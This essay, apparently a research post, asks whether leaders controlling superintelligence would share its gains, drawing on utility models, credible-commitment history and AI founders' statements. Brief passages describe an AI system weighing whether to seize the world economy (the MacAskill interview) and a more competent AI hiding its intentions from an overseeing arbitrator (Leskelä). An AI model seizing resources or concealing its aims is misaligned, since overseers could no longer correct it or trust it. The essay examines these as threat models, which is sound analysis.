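A leader who kept control of a superintelligence could still be generous with what it produced. On a hopeful view, even a mostly selfish leader would share, because advanced AI could create so much wealth that making everyone else rich would cost the leader almost nothing. If that is right, outsiders could rely on the leaders of AI projects without having to believe they are unusually good people.

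### The case for cheap generosity

This argument draws mainly on a paper by Bostrom and colleagues on policy for superintelligent AI. They discuss satiable values, wants that a modest share of resources can almost wholly fulfil, so that more resources add little. Applied to a single leader, their reasoning has four premises.

1. Advanced AI makes whoever controls it vastly richer than anyone is today.
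2. The leader's wants for herself are satiable.
3. She cares at least slightly how other people fare.
4. Other people's welfare competes with her own wants only for resources, and she has no other objection to it.

A leader who cared even slightly about other people would satisfy her own wants with a small part of an almost unlimited fortune and spend some of the rest on everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues call this slight generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They say policy should try to secure it, but they do not predict that leaders will have it.

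Their figures show why a small quantity might be enough. Paying every person $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion, nearly four times the world's output in 2017. If output grew about 75-fold, or roughly six doublings, the same payment would take only 5% of it. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, but the economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month.

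If resources were almost unlimited, the difference between a state that gives 0.1% of its income to foreigners and one that gives 10% might hardly matter, while the difference between 0.1% and nothing could be enormous. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that keeping altruism from ending up at zero is more important than raising its average level. They also note that a single all-powerful actor would be enough if it were magnanimous.

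Carl Shulman, who is thanked in the paper for his comments, used similar arithmetic with Bostrom in the paper where they consider leaving humans 0.01% of all resources. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who is also thanked, had argued for optimism on other grounds in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argues that patient people gain influence over time because they save more and plan further ahead, and he finds that people's stated wishes for the distant future are mostly generous. He also thinks that altruists with only 1% of the resources would still create most of the future's value, by his own standards. On that view, a selfish leader would not have to be generous to everyone for the future to go well, as long as she left the altruists a small share.

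Christiano conceded to a commenter that values could change significantly during the transition to machine intelligence, before patient people had time to prevail. A later reply, *Should we expect the future to be good*, concludes that too many unknown factors will interact to shape the future for anyone to put a precise probability on its being good. If one leader gains decisive power within a few years, the slow process Christiano describes may not help at all.

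### Three leaders with 10²⁰ stars

How much satisfaction a leader would lose by sharing depends on how her satisfaction grows with her resources, which economists describe with a utility function. Suppose she controls *R* = 10²⁰ stars, the upper end of the range that Bostrom and colleagues give for the number humanity could reach.

If her utility is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in stars adds the same amount of utility. All 10²⁰ stars give her a utility of ln(10²⁰) = 46.05. Giving away half leaves 5 × 10¹⁹ stars and a utility of 45.36, so she loses 1.5% of her utility. Giving away 99.9% leaves 10¹⁷ stars and a utility of 39.14, a loss of 15%.

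If her utility is bounded, it approaches a maximum as her wealth grows. Suppose it is *R*/(*R* + *k*), where *R* is the number of stars she owns and *k* = 10⁶, so that a million stars bring her halfway to the maximum of 1. Owning all 10²⁰ stars leaves her about 10⁻¹⁴ short of the maximum. She could not notice the loss from giving away half of them, which raises the shortfall to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or even 99.9%, which raises it to about 10⁻¹¹.

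If her utility is linear, every star is worth as much as every other, and she loses exactly the share she gives.

| Share given away | Logarithmic | Bounded | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 10⁻¹⁵% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 10⁻¹²% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 15% | 10⁻⁹% | 99.9% |

The logarithmic function is a common first guess because, as *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* points out, self-reported happiness rises with the logarithm of income both between and within countries. But nobody has observed incomes that differ by a factor of 10²⁰, so this is a very long extrapolation. The percentages also depend on where utility is zero, which here is at one star. If it were zero at a billion stars, giving away 99.9% would reduce the logarithmic leader's utility by 27%.

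The three leaders differ even more in the risks they would take before anyone has won. Suppose each can either accept a guaranteed 0.1% of the stars or fight for all of them, and keeps only one star if she loses. The logarithmic leader fights only if her chance of winning is above 85%. The bounded leader fights only if her chance of losing is below about one in 100 billion. The linear leader fights whenever her chance of winning is above one in a thousand.

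MacAskill made the same point about AI systems in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026). If the world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars, a system that values every extra dollar equally and has a 50% chance of seizing it all would need at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt. A risk-averse system would accept far less, and so would a person.

Sharing also avoids the destruction that fighting causes. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that when resources are about to expand enormously, what a side might lose in a conflict can easily outweigh the extra it would gain by taking a grossly disproportionate share. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, likewise expects that rivals with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. These arguments have some force even for a leader who values each additional unit of resources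 as much as the last, but only while her rivals can still hurt her.

### Why an idealist may share less than an egoist

A leader can have linear utility without being greedy, because some of the most impartial moral theories have this form. A leader who wants as many good lives as possible, and who thinks every galaxy is best used for the same purpose, values the last galaxy as much as the first. An egoist who has everything she wants can give up the rest, but this leader sees each galaxy she gives up as a loss of the good lives she would have filled it with.

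How much she loses depends on how the recipients would use the stars. Let *q* be the value of their use of a star, by her standards, as a fraction of the value of her own use. If she gives away a share *s* of the stars, she loses a fraction *s*(1 − *q*) of the value she could have had. If she thinks other people would use the stars half as well as she would, she loses 25% by giving away half of them. For that loss to be smaller than the logarithmic egoist's 1.5%, *q* must be above 0.97, so she must believe that other people's plans are almost exactly as good as hers. Conviction about astronomical goods can therefore weaken a commitment to share, most of all in leaders who are surest that they know what the best future is.

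Some philosophical arguments would make her surer that *q* is low. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, points out that even two people who both want to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. In an earlier essay in the same series, "Better Futures", they argued that the vast majority of experiences probably yield less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones.

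The idealist could still look after everyone now alive. On the lower estimate in Bostrom's 2003 paper, one star can support ten billion people, so keeping today's population in comfort would take about one star out of 10²⁰. But owning so many stars would not make her more willing to give one up, because a linear leader values a star the same whether she owns ten or 10²⁰. She will support the living if she thinks their lives are worth a star, but that gives her no reason to hand over a galaxy or let them decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

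Selfish leaders may have linear wants too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more copies of herself or shrines to her image. In a summary of their essay, MacAskill imagines people collecting galaxies "like stamps". Once she was comfortable, a leader with even one such want would put her remaining wealth toward it, so she would have no useless surplus.

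Today's billionaires' giving is some evidence of what leaders would share, though it is hard to interpret. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return yields $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. A footnote adds that giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend, because they reinvest most of their income. Most have so far not given away most of their wealth, perhaps because they are saving to give later, as Anthropic's founders have pledged to do, or perhaps because they simply like owning companies.

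An idealist may still share resources if she doubts her convictions enough. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone unsure which moral view is right should accommodate each plausible view whenever that requires almost no sacrifice. MacAskill told Wiblin about a theory he is developing, the "saturation view", on which further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. Total value has a ceiling on this theory, and variety adds to it, so a leader who accepted it would have less reason to want every galaxy for one purpose. Its main drawback is that more suffering of an existing kind also counts for less and less, however many beings endure it.

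### Power, spite and authority

Positional goods, such as fame, rank or control over a government, cannot be shared out at any level of wealth, because their worth depends on having more of them than other people. An AI project that made everybody a billionaire still could not make everybody the most powerful person in the world. If a leader cares about her share of the total, she loses half of what she values by giving half away, whether the total is a thousand stars or 10²⁰. Her wants then behave like the linear ones in the table, and growth does not make her more willing to share.

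Bostrom and colleagues think that most people's desire for power can be satisfied, and that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. This is plausible for typical people, but whoever ends up controlling a superintelligence is unlikely to be typical. MacAskill told Wiblin that Stalin, Hitler and Mao were far from random people who happened to acquire total power, and described them as psychopathic and sadistic. Company founders do not rise by the same methods as dictators, so these examples are weak evidence about Altman or Amodei, though stronger evidence about a ruler who might seize a project from them.

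Spite and ideology undermine the hopeful argument more directly, because the argument assumes that a leader's only objection to other people's welfare is the resources it takes. A leader who wants heretics or enemies to suffer will not become kinder when helping them takes a smaller share of those resources, and greater wealth would also make it easier to harm them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects on similar grounds to a model in the "Better Futures" series that treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between zero and one. That product can't be negative, but it is easy to imagine futures that are worse than nothing. The model can therefore account for a leader who wastes the future, but not for one who makes it bad.

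A leader could also be sincerely generous but keep all the authority, like the imagined project that gives away its cures and rules the world. She could then stop the gifts whenever she liked. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which gave those people some leverage. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from elites or the public. They also favour spreading power widely enough that each person keeps a decent degree of control over her own life, because most people's desire for power is satiable. Their case for magnanimity supports sharing medicine and income, but that sharing would not give people a say in how the leader governs them.

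### Whether values would converge or could trade

The hopeful argument therefore depends on some process that corrects a leader's values or makes her bargain with people whose values differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine both possibilities. They reject what *How hard to achieve is eutopia* calls the "easy eutopia" view, that many different paths would lead society to a near-best outcome even if it didn't aim at any precise idea of the good.

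MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligent advisers would lead everyone to agree on what is truly good, though a surprising number of their early readers believed it. Such moral convergence would be the simplest solution, because even a dictator might then choose well. But politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and a ruler could do the same with AI. People agree that health and wealth are good partly because these are useful for almost any goal, and that agreement could break down once technology lets everybody pursue their final goals directly. The essay compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

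If there are objective moral truths, the authors expect them to seem alien, so people might learn them and still not want to act on them. If there are none, the authors see little reason to expect different people to reach the same conclusions on reflection. Christiano was more hopeful. He guessed that a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse.

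MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic about moral trade, where people with different values make exchanges that each side thinks improve the world. Suppose environmentalists mainly want to preserve nature on Earth, while utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible. The environmentalists could have the Earth and the utilitarians could have the distant galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could also build one society with both. Superintelligent negotiators would find more such bargains and make contracts easier to enforce.

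Trade works worst when both sides hold linear views, since each has its own best use for every galaxy. Even a compromise that satisfied both almost perfectly would only about double what each could get alone. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. For example, two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

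The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* covers a current version of this problem. Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human, while others hope for worthy AI successors with quite different values. Moorhouse thinks the two groups may be able to trade, though they could disagree profoundly about what should happen once the immediate dangers have passed.

### Why the number of people in power matters

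Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) shows how sharing power could produce generosity even among selfish people. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but few would pay for alone. The paper models ten billion people with a total wealth of $100 trillion. They care about their own basic needs, with diminishing returns, and about a private luxury (simulated copies of themselves). They also care about a shared good, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people, but value each dollar spent on it five billion times less than a dollar spent on the luxury.

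If one person owns everything, she spends $400 on her basic needs and the rest on copies of herself. If ten billion people hold equal shares and cannot coordinate, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs and $96 trillion on copies. If they can agree that everybody contributes, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which more than makes up for how little she cares about it. They then spend $1 trillion on basic needs and $99 trillion on the shared good. People in the model are equally selfish in all three cases, but the sole owner gives nothing to the shared good because she has nobody to make a deal with.

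The result depends on people's utility functions. If private wants have a firm limit, a sole ruler may fund more of the shared good than a coordinated public would, because she has only her own wants to satisfy first. If people always devote a fixed fraction of their wealth to moral causes, which Forethought thinks resembles how they behave now, neither coordination nor how widely power is spread makes a difference. Coordination is difficult because each person would prefer that everyone else paid. Forethought found no reliable voluntary scheme and tentatively favours governments that can tax people for goods they have voted for.

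Bargaining can also involve threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them to extract resources from someone who does care. *Convergence and Compromise* calculates that if people used 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats, and bad outcomes mattered 100 times as much as good ones, the future would be worse than nothing. Partly because of such threats, MacAskill's best guess is that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is only 5% to 10% of what it could be.

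A leader who accepted all this might conclude that she should gather as much power as possible, because she can't rely on anyone else to share her values. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that conclusion for ordinary people. Someone with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime and still barely affect the future, so she would do more good by helping humanity as a whole to choose well. But they admit in a footnote that this reasoning works only "if you are not already extremely powerful". The founder of a leading AI project may soon be that powerful, and would then need another reason to hold back, such as respect for other people's rights or serious doubt about her own judgement.

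The best time to agree on sharing may be before anyone has built superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues point out that as long as nobody knows who will build it, most people would benefit from a scheme that, like insurance, redistributed part of the winner's gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people who are not yet rich still most value the things they can have enough of, so a deal made now could give many of them most of what they want. After superintelligence arrives, the winner may want only more galaxies and may no longer need the other parties.

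## What makes a promise credible over decades

A deal to share the gains from superintelligence, made before anyone knows who will build it, helps only if whoever builds it later keeps the deal. Economists and political scientists have long studied promises like this, mostly those that governments make when they borrow money or announce policies. They call a promise a credible commitment if others have reason to believe its maker will keep it even when doing so goes against the maker's interests.

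### How giving up a choice can help

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. His word alone doesn't prove this, but he can make it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who has seen the bet knows this, so the buyer gets a better price by giving up the option to pay more.

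Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue. Schelling describes this right as the power to make a promise. An AI project that nobody could sue, fine or shut down would have lost that power.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why even well-meaning leaders need to bind themselves. Suppose society is better off with no houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best policy is to build levees. Even if the government announces that it will never build levees, people who expect it to do whatever is best at the time will build houses there, and the government will then protect them. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today includes a later action that will no longer look best when the time comes. Kydland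 and Prescott stress that the policymakers need not be "stupid or evil". They may weigh the whole future correctly, but nothing makes them consider how expectations about their choice affected decisions people have already made.

An AI project's promise to share has the same weakness. While the project is small, the promise can help it recruit idealistic researchers and win patience from regulators and the public. Once the researchers have built the system, the project already has those benefits. A leader who asks only what would be best from now on may then find a sincere argument for spending the money some other way.

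The usual picture of self-binding comes from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas. The social theorist Jon Elster has written about the story for decades. *Ulysses Revisited*, the first part of his book, explains that people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. To do this, they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid finding out that it exists.

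In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster says he has changed his mind about whether constitutions are a form of self-binding. His mentor Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian, had told him that politicians never set out to tie their own hands, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-makers mainly bind themselves. He points out that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears. Founders who write a charter for an AI project likewise bind employees, shareholders and later directors, and they may reserve the power to amend it.

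### The English Crown and its lenders

The English Crown is the best-known case of a ruler who gained by losing power. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, distinguish between rulers who build a record of keeping promises and rulers who accept constraints that prevent them from breaking promises. They think a good record alone has very seldom been enough, because sooner or later rulers ran short of money. In 1617, for example, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan and made the lenders renew it, and the lenders were not repaid until 1628.

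In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. After that, the Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan, raise a tax or dismiss a judge without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lend. In nine years the government's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million, or from 2–3% of national output to about 40%. The interest on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders who feared default would have asked for more interest on a larger debt. The limits on William's power helped him borrow the money for a major war against France.

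Scholars dispute how much changed in 1688. Cox (2012) agrees with North and Weingast that access to credit changed, but also describes research that found no sharp change in many other phenomena at the Revolution. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving several bodies a veto can make a government more credible, but that this depends on the partisan interests in the society; a veto does not protect lenders if the people who hold it would profit from a default.

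The Crown's opponents forced these changes on it, often violently, and North and Weingast think England might have developed as France and Spain did if the Crown had possessed a standing army. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the leaders of AI projects will voluntarily design strong limits on themselves. A project with automated workers and security would be better able to resist such limits than the Stuarts were.

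### Sincerity, credibility and enforceability

A promise can be sincere without being credible or enforceable. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would like to promise not to inform on him. Even if the prisoner is sincere, the kidnapper has no reason to believe him, and no court would enforce the promise.

A promise can be credible without being sincere or enforceable. Medieval kings mostly repaid their loans because they wanted to borrow again. A lender could rely on that motive even if the king was willing to cheat, and even though no court could make him pay.

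A promise can be enforceable without being sincere or believed. Suppose a factory owner signs a confidential settlement that lets a regulator fine him for dumping waste. He would start dumping again if he could, but the regulator can make him comply. His neighbours know his record but not the settlement, so they don't believe his public assurances.

### When a leader keeps a promise

Let *p* be the chance that others catch and punish a breach, *F* the penalty, *w* the strength of the leader's own wish to keep the promise, and *g* the gain from breaking it. The last three are all measures of what matters to the leader at the moment of temptation. The leader keeps the promise as long as

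*pF* + *w* ≥ *g*

The figures in this table are invented, in billions of dollars, but they show how the terms might change as a project grows.

| Stage | Gain *g* | Chance *p* | Penalty *F* | *pF* | Least *w* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and dependent on investors | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Leading its industry | 50 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Beyond every enforcer | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

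The penalty for breaking a promise grows with the project at first, because a trillion-dollar company has more to lose from a lawsuit or boycott than a start-up. It shrinks again when the project stops needing the people who could impose it. North and Weingast note that medieval kings who usually honoured their debts repudiated them when a more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Knights Templar in similar circumstances. A project whose AI systems could replace its staff, suppliers and customers would likewise have less to lose by breaking its promises to them.

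The chance of getting caught breaking a promise could rise or fall. Regulators and journalists watch a large company more closely than a small one, but a project that uses AI for most of its work has fewer employees who might talk. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, discusses promises between AI systems and warns that when one side is much more competent than the other, hiding its intentions may become a workable strategy. She considers a powerful arbitrator that would check whether the others meant their promises. It would have to stay far more capable than any of them, even as they grew. A government or an auditor would struggle to keep such a lead over a project with its own superintelligence.

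The gain *g* grows with the prize if the leader's values are linear or positional, but it may stay small however large the prize if those values are satiable.

Penalties also tend to arrive later than gains. North and Weingast observe that rulers whose survival was at stake cared much less about the future, and that there is a long history of default under the strain of major wars. A leader who believes the project will collapse this year unless it breaks its promise will care little about a fine three years from now. Enforcement can therefore fail in a crisis even when the courts can still punish the company.

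A promise is safer when several bodies with different interests must all approve a breach. Suppose each of three bodies has a 30% chance of approving a given breach. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 2.7%. If they share the same interests and always vote alike, the chance remains 30%, so the extra vetoes add no protection.

Once a project is too powerful for anyone to enforce its leader's promise, *pF* is zero and only the leader's own wish to keep the promise remains. Whether that wish lasts depends partly on how people's values change. The condition also assumes that a large enough gain can outweigh the wish, and some people refuse to weigh the two at all, so their *w* is in effect unlimited. But outsiders can't easily tell such a leader from one who has never faced a large enough temptation.

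### The arithmetic of duration

If a commitment has the same chance *f* of failing every year, it survives *n* years with a probability of (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of failure | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

These rates are only illustrations. A promise with a 2% risk of being broken each year would more likely than not be broken within 35 years, though a board that accepted that risk every year might think it was being careful. To have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, a promise needs a yearly risk of about 0.2%.

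In practice, the risk of a broken promise changes over time. It can fall as people get used to an arrangement, which is part of how North and Weingast explain why England's lenders grew more confident. In an AI project, it may rise as the leaders stand to gain more by breaking their promise. If the risk is 1% in each of nineteen ordinary years and 40% in the twentieth, when the project gains decisive power, the promise has about a 50% chance of lasting all twenty years. The nineteen good years would be poor evidence about the twentieth, because the leaders would not have faced the same temptation before.

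Because projects differ in reliability, promises are more likely to last for decades than the table suggests. Suppose half of all projects have such good rules and leaders that they never break their promise, while each of the others has a 4% chance of breaking it every year. The average risk in the first year is 2%. After 50 years, 56% of the projects would still be keeping their promise, compared with 36% if they all faced a constant 2% risk each year. Nearly nine in ten of the survivors would be from the reliable half. An old promise therefore deserves more trust than a new one, at least in the conditions it has already survived.

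The failure of one safeguard can also cause others to fail. Before 1688 the Crown issued new charters to many English boroughs so that its opponents would lose their seats. In the mid-1680s these boroughs sent 104 members to Parliament, only one of whom belonged to the opposition Whigs. That left few people in Parliament to resist the king. The leaders of an AI project could similarly weaken several safeguards at once by replacing a few independent directors, so multiplying the safeguards' separate chances of failure underestimates the chance that they all fail.

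### How lock-in changes the horizon

The English recovered from several failed constitutions between their civil war and 1688. With superintelligence there may be no second attempt, because the first project to gain decisive power could lock in the outcome permanently. In that case the promise has to last only until the decisive choices have been made, not for a century. If those choices all fall within five years and the promise has a 2% chance of failing each year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting long enough.

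But in those years, breaking the promise would bring the greatest gains and its enforcers would be weakest. If the chance of a breach is 20% a year, a promise has a 33% chance of lasting five years, slightly lower than the 36% chance of lasting 50 years when the yearly risk is 2%.

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that what the leaders fix at that moment may last for a very long time. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but engineers could in principle copy an AI system and its aims exactly, as often as they liked.

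It therefore matters whether the leaders give up the power to break their promise or only refrain from using it. Once they have spread control so widely that nobody can take it back, they no longer have a promise to keep. But if they hold on to all the power and share the proceeds, the promise could fail in any later year. Even if the chance of failure were only 0.1% a year, the promise would have just a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Leskelä makes a similar point about her arbitrator, which the parties might need only during an unstable early period if they end up locked into a reasonably cooperative state.

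### The cost of binding too early

Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do and that his ship would soon be past them. In an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The crew had a fairly easy case, since he had warned them that he would beg to be released. A board in 2040 whose founder wants to change a promise from 2026 would have a harder one, because the directors couldn't be sure whether power had corrupted him or he had learned something.

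An earlier decision is not always wiser than a later one. Founders often write a charter when they are excited, short of money and eager to recruit. On the traditional account, which Elster (2003) examines in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, people instead bind themselves with a calm decision to prevent emotional ones later.

A rule that nobody can change may enforce a mistake. The second part of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who thought it reasonable to have laws that even a king cannot repeal and cited the Persian laws in chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. But in that chapter, jealous officials persuade King Darius to decree that anyone who prays to a god or man other than him in the next thirty days must go into the lions' den. They then catch his trusted adviser Daniel praying. The king tries until sunset to save Daniel but cannot revoke his own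 law, so he sends him to the lions. Daniel survives only because an angel rescues him. Similarly, an AI company that irrevocably promised in its first year to publish every model it built would have to publish a model even if it knew the model could help criminals break into hospitals.

As a compromise, Kydland and Prescott suggest simple rules that take a long time to change except in an emergency. For instance, a legislature could pass changes that take effect only two years later. That would restrain a central bank, but two years might cover most of the period in which superintelligence arrives. The exception also gives a great deal of power to whoever can declare an emergency.

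Leaders can avoid rigidity by making the promise vague, but then almost any conduct will satisfy it. Schelling gives an example from 1950, when the US agency running the Marshall Plan, which gave aid to Europe after the war, said it would give more to countries with especially sound policies and less to others. It had not decided what each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked whether it had kept the promise, and this made the plan hard to believe. A promise to "benefit humanity" has the same defect. A company could point to a free chatbot or a new drug as a benefit, and nobody could show how much more it owed.

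Schelling recommends tying commitments to acts that others can see, even if the dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. Bostrom's windfall clause does this with a threshold of a trillion dollars a year in profit. The figure is arbitrary, but an auditor could tell whether a company had exceeded it and whether it had handed over the excess. Leaders who don't yet know the best policy could also commit to a procedure instead, for example by promising never to change the project's aims without the consent of people they cannot appoint or dismiss.

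### Four tests for any structure

A structure meant to hold leaders to the common good has to name someone with the power to punish a breach and a reason to use it. From 1694 the English government's lenders had both. They owned the new Bank of England, which handled the government's loans and would have had to stop payment at once if the government had failed to pay its interest, so a default would have cut off the government's own credit. A promise to all of humanity has about eight billion beneficiaries, none of whom has an obvious right to act for the rest. The best enforcer is probably someone whom a breach would hurt directly and whom the project cannot do without.

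A promise's credibility also depends on who can release the leaders from it. Schelling noticed that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the house buyer's bet. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis about constitutions, describes a related "non-bindingness problem", which is that people who can impose a rule on themselves can usually lift it. Leaders who can amend their own charter are therefore not strongly bound by it, and needing the consent of people they choose binds them only slightly more.

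Outsiders can also ask what the leaders have given up so far to keep their promise. Years in which nobody stood to gain from breaking it prove little. Schelling suggests dividing a large commitment into small ones. For example, two people who have each agreed to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does can pay in instalments, so that each risks little at a time and can see whether the other keeps paying. An AI project could likewise give up small amounts of money or control long before it had a great deal to give up. This evidence is limited because someone planning one enormous breach has good reason to keep every small promise until then.

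Finally, outsiders have to be able to observe a breach. A man who buys votes in a secret ballot can't tell whether the voters voted as agreed, so Schelling says he may have to pay them only if his candidate wins. People outside an AI project also can't see what aims its engineers are training into a system. They may have to rely on things they can check, such as who has the authority to change those aims and whether an independent auditor has seen the training records. Parliament faced a version of this problem with the Crown's spending, and soon after 1688 it won, for the first time, the right to audit the accounts.

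## What founders believe and whether their values last

Once nobody can punish an AI project for breaking its promises, whether it keeps them depends on how much its leaders want to. Their essays, private emails and past decisions give some evidence of what they want now. It is harder to judge what they will want in twenty years, and the best clues come from other people who gained power or once held strong ideals.

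### What the founders say they want

Most of the founders describe the benefits of AI mainly as present welfare. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, speed up economic growth and bring a renaissance of democracy. He adds that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that he wants a future where "everyone can have an excellent life". In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that OpenAI's three current goals are to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy while sharing the gains, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, similarly promised in his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* to give each person an AI that helps them pursue their own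 goals.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Wired in 2025 that AI could cure terrible diseases, and that people would then "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". Elon Musk promises abundance for people now alive, but when he merged his AI company xAI with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, he spoke of extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he favoured building an AI that cares about all sentient life. He accepted that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. In that case, an AI that simply added up every sentient being's welfare would give humans very little weight.

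A founder who never mentions astronomical goods may still care about them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) says he avoids talking about space exploration and uploaded minds (human minds running on computers) partly because it makes people take claims about AI less seriously. Because that reason concerns persuasion, we can't infer from it what he hopes for. He also thinks it is dangerous to view companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", which is a commitment about who should decide, whatever the goal.

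Altman was once more open about the distant future. In 2023 he sent a draft of OpenAI's post *Planning for AGI and beyond* to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The draft said OpenAI wanted AGI to help humanity "maximally flourish in the universe", a phrase that stayed in the published version. Soares liked the sentiment but thought the post undersold what was coming. He expected interstellar probes, uploaded minds and civilisations running on computers, and said it would be virtuous for Altman to say so if he expected them too. Altman instead added a vague line about scientific knowledge that changes "the limits of possibility".

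Altman and Soares disagreed more sharply about control. Altman wanted people to share AGI's benefits, access to it and its governance. Soares fully endorsed sharing the benefits but thought sharing access and governance early on would be reckless. He also opposed letting a small group rule the world.

Altman's tone has since changed. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that his April principles focused increasingly on the present. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* remarked that he mentioned AGI only in passing, although eleven months earlier he had written that humanity was "past the event horizon". He may want different things now, but he may also have been writing for a larger audience of people who use OpenAI's products and worry about their jobs.

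### Evidence that they mean it

Some founders warned about AI before there was much money in doing so. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that he was working on AI risk by 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. So neither man is likely to have invented the danger to sell a product. But fear of a technology is weak evidence of concern for the common good, because a person who fears it may simply want to control it. In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

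Warnings that founders made once money was at stake are harder to interpret. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls AI such a "glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it. Quartz wrote that the essay also read as a "positioning statement", since Amodei runs a company competing for that prize. The essay could be both a sincere warning and a way to position the company.

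Private emails are better evidence, because their authors weren't writing for the public. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of them public. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating who would run a new for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent Musk an email titled "Honest Thoughts". According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they told him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want to control it, but they thought the negotiation had shown otherwise. He had also said he hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the job so that everyone would know who was in charge.

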